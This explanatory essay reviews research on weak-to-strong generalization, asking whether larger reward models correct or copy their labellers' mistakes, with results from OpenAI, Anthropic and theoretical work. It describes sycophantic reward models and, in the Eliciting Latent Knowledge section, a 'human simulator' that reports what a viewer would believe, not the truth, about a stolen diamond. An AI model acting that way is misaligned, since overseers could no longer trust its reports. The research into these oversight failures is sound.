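Shapira and colleagues' result on sycophancy assumes a reward model that reproduces its labellers' votes exactly. Large pretrained models don't always do that, and sometimes the difference helps the developers. Before a model is trained on votes, it is pretrained on textbooks, worked solutions, code and arguments about what makes an answer good. It may therefore already represent much of what the labellers were trying to judge, so that the votes only need to indicate which of its concepts to use. If labellers overlook one faulty proof in five, their votes could still train the model to reward correctness, and it could then give low scores to the faulty proofs they missed. If so, a larger reward model could correct label error as well as fit error.

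### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the labellers' place. They trained the small model, called the supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. To find out how well the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. The accuracy of that copy is the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

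PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 50%. A student of any size that copied the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The supervisor's labels define the label target, and the correct labels represent the intended reward. A positive PGR therefore means the student's fit error has cancelled part of the label error.

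The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The share recovered (PGR) rose with the size of the student and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size.

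The third task was reward modelling, using the comparisons behind ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues left the reason for the difference open. The correct labels were people's choices, so any bias that ChatGPT's labellers shared counted as correct. A student that recovered the whole gap would have overcome the small model's mistakes, but might have copied the labellers' mistakes more closely. The study measured only the students' accuracy and did not optimize a language model against any of them.

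### Larger students copied less, longer training copied more

Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller ones did on test questions that the supervisor got wrong. This was unexpected, because larger students have more capacity to learn the supervisor's errors and were rewarded in training for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger ones to fit, at least from limited data. The falling reliance on style in WorldPM's larger reward models is similar, except that those models were agreeing more with their labels.

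Students of every size still copied some errors. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so their agreement rate would equal the supervisor's accuracy. The measured agreement rate was often noticeably higher.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the end of a single pass over the data. The student had learned the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorized particular examples, since it had seen each one at most once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward modelling and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

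Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student plainly trained on weak labels should learn to imitate them perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Their larger students therefore did better for a given amount of training, but this doesn't mean that larger students would converge to a different result.

One remedy, used by Burns and colleagues, is to replace each label with a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's current prediction rounded to 0 (false) or 1 (true). If the supervisor gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, the student predicts that it is false, and the student's prediction has a weight of 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training now pushes the student towards "false". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25%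 to nearly 80%.

The best results for reward modelling came from first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without any votes. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. When combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, it raised PGR to between 30% and 40%. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have given the student extra information about quality.

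A student model that repeats its supervisor's mistakes can still hold more accurate information internally. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels, froze them, and used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to their activations. Its accuracy averaged 78%. The same kind of classifier averaged 72% on pretrained models that had not been trained on the weak labels, and training the full model on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the network, although this still required some correct labels.

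### When a poor fit to the labels helps

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a condition under which a student must beat its supervisor. Measuring every error as an average squared difference, they show that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − difference between student and supervisor.

The student improves on the supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the supervisor's labels. To prove this, suppose that each scoring rule is a point in space, and that the rules the student can represent form a convex set (one that contains every weighted average of its members) that includes the correct rule. Training picks the point in the set closest to the supervisor's rule. The lines from that point to the supervisor's rule and to the correct rule meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem,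 the supervisor's squared distance from the correct rule is then at least the student's squared distance from the correct rule plus the squared distance between the student and the supervisor.

For example, suppose the intended reward is an answer's quality, but the labels are the sum of its quality and length, which are independent and each have variance 1. The labels then have an error of 1. A student that can represent only quality learns the intended reward, so it has no error even though it differs from the labels by 1. A student that can represent both features copies the labels exactly, including their error of 1, like the larger reward model in the flattery example.

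The gain in this theorem comes from what the student can't represent, not from its size. A larger pretrained model benefits if its features make the truth easy to express and the labellers' mistakes hard. The convexity condition holds when developers train only the last layer of a network. If they train all of it, a large network can represent almost any labels, and whether it avoids the mistakes depends on how much data it sees and when training stops. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to losses that compare probabilities and advises against training a strong model too long on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes other recent theory as showing that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows those mistakes to be corrected.

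In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of supervisor and student models on 15 datasets. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that students gained more on tasks where their predictions were less like their supervisor's. They also found that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Developers who use one strong model to label data for another may therefore get less correction of labelling mistakes than the 2023 results suggest.

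### Two rules that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why such correction can't be relied on. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Developers train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases that people can judge from the video. The training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out about the room, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

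When people label every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so the labels don't determine which one the system learns. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it predicts the mistakes too. Christiano and colleagues add that the human simulator may also be the simpler rule. A direct translator has to connect the system's detailed picture of the world to human concepts, which may take more work than imitating a person's rougher reasoning.

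The same choice arises for a reward model, which could learn how good an answer is or how a labeller would rate it. Suppose labellers prefer the worse answer in 5% of comparisons, and one reward model copies these mistakes while another judges correctly. If each model scores its preferred answer one unit higher in those comparisons, and the two give identical scores in all others, the model that copies the mistakes has an average loss 0.05 lower. This advantage is small, and a model may not learn the mistakes in a short training run if they follow no simple pattern, but the advantage does not shrink as the dataset grows.

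*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even an observer who can predict a person's behaviour perfectly can't tell what the person wants without further assumptions. Behaviour depends on two unknowns: what the person wants, and how the person turns wants into choices. Any set of wants fits any behaviour if the person's way of choosing is suitably irrational. When labellers vote for the longer answer, they may want length and judge it correctly, or want quality and mistake length for it. They may even want bad answers and choose wrongly every time. Without further assumptions, an AI system that acts on its best guess can't rule out wants under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

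Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to separate labellers' mistakes from their preferences. One of the simplest explanations is that people always choose what they want, which for a reward model means assuming the labels contain no errors. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same complexity, in which people want the opposite and choose the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply. Ferrara and colleagues' proof covers a special case of this problem, in which labellers favour one attribute of an answer.

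Pretraining may supply some of those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and the text that language models learn from is full of such judgements. A model that has read many complaints about padded writing has a reason to treat a vote for padding as a lapse. But it also learns from the same text what people tend to say and believe, including when they are wrong, and its own judgement can also be wrong. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that training on weak labels does not converge on the truth. Mixing two biased sources, such as what a model learned earlier and the new labels, generally doesn't either.

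### Whether people's mistakes are easier to copy

Small models make mistakes because they lack ability, and those mistakes may look irregular to a larger model, while human bias can be much more regular. To test the effect of this difference, Burns and colleagues took correct labels and introduced different kinds of error at the same rate. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely with the kind of error. When the errors were random, accuracy often improved throughout training, because the student had no pattern in them to learn. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a small model's errors.

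They also built a case in which the student could represent the supervisor's rule exactly. Both were linear classifiers on the same activations, but the supervisor used only some of them. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When they added random errors to the supervisor's labels, the student averaged those errors out and recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, but it kept the supervisor's systematic errors.

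In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's opinion, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the method that gives weight to the student's own verdict, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

A labeller's taste for length, bold text or agreement with the user is closer to these easy errors than to a small model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model learned a preference for bold text from a few hundred planted pairs. Burns and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because models pretrained on human writing will become very good at predicting what people say. None of the student models in their experiments had been pretrained on the supervisors' outputs. They also warn that the students'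 pretraining data may have included many of the test tasks, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Both differences suggest that the 2023 results overstate how well a reward model would correct its human labellers' mistakes.

Some human mistakes are more complicated, however. If a labeller misses a subtle bug because the code is long and the deadline is close, the error depends on the details of the code. A strong model might recognize the bug more easily than it could predict who will miss it. A larger model is most likely to help with errors like this, where the labellers lacked knowledge that the model has.

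### Weak labels for reward models since 2023

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the reward-modelling test with open models. The supervisors had 1 billion parameters (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen), and the students had 8 billion. The table shows each student's accuracy gain over its supervisor, in percentage points, after plain training on weak labels.

| Preference dataset | Llama: gain | Llama: PGR | Qwen: gain | Qwen: PGR |
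|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | 32% | −3.1 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | +3.1 | 99% | +0.5 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | +1.7 | 73% | −0.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | 123% | +1.5 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.9 | 146% | +0.8 | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | +1.0 | 56% | −0.5 | −19% |

Many of these percentages are far above the 10% from 2023, but they are misleading because the gaps between supervisor and ceiling were small. On Anthropic Helpful, the ceiling was only about a quarter of a point above the supervisor, so the Qwen student's PGR of 173% is a gain of less than half a point. In three of the six Qwen tests, the student did worse than the small model that had labelled its data.

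Le and colleagues then tested the students on datasets from other sources. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by only 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful. Stopping training early raised this margin to 3.8 points, and penalizing changes from the pretrained model's activations raised it to 8.2. Both methods limit how far the labels can move the student from what it had already learned, so one would expect them to help if the correction comes from pretraining.

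On unfamiliar datasets, though, plain students fell on average 6.4 points short of the ceiling across all the tests, and weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. The rest was coverage error, which a better supervisor would not have removed, since it remained even with the datasets' original labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic researchers Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents search for better methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days.

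One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how reliable each weak label is and uses Bayes' rule to combine that estimate with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the label favours answer A and such labels are right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 21%, and the method overrides the label. If the strong model gives B only a 55% chance, the combined probability for A is 66% and the method keeps the label.

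When the team tried this method on production preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences on those comparisons were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which depends on the correct labels. Developers would lack this feedback when nobody knows the right answers.

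### Human labels against the model's own judgement

All these studies use small models as labellers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) instead compares human labels with labels that a pretrained model gives without human help. The method starts from a few random labels and adds more one at a time, choosing the label that the model finds most likely given all the others. It removes contradictions, such as rating A above B and B above A. It always keeps a change that makes the whole set easier to predict, and accepts other changes less often as the search goes on. The resulting labels fit a single concept the model already has.

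On Alpaca, a set of comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own labels did substantially better than one trained on crowdworkers' labels. But each crowdworker label used for training came from one person, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. The model trained on its own labels may have done better by avoiding individuals' random mistakes. A bias shared by most crowdworkers would also appear in the majority votes and be counted as correct.

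A second task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, so the correct answer did not depend on labellers' judgement. People were right 60% of the time on the test posts. The model reached 80% with its own labels, as well as it did with correct ones, but did worse when the researchers prompted it with human labels, so its knowledge had not fully overcome the labellers' mistakes. This was a hard test, because the 48 human labels in the prompt were right only 54% of the time and so gave little indication of the task.

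The researchers also trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4, and used it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. This chatbot scored about the same on average as one trained on production-grade human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. This is rare evidence from an optimized language model. But the judge was another Anthropic reward model, so any bias it shared with either chatbot would not have lowered that chatbot's scores.

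Relying on the model's own concepts works poorly when the developers want something unusual. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, the model did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem doesn't favour mentioning the sun. The model can learn such a preference only from labels, and a method that overrides surprising labels could discard those labels as mistakes.

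One compromise is to have the model check human labels rather than replace them. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) used language models to flag and correct human labels that seemed unreasonable in subjective labelling tasks. Models trained on the corrected labels generalized slightly better than those trained on the originals, while training on the language models' own predictions made performance substantially worse.
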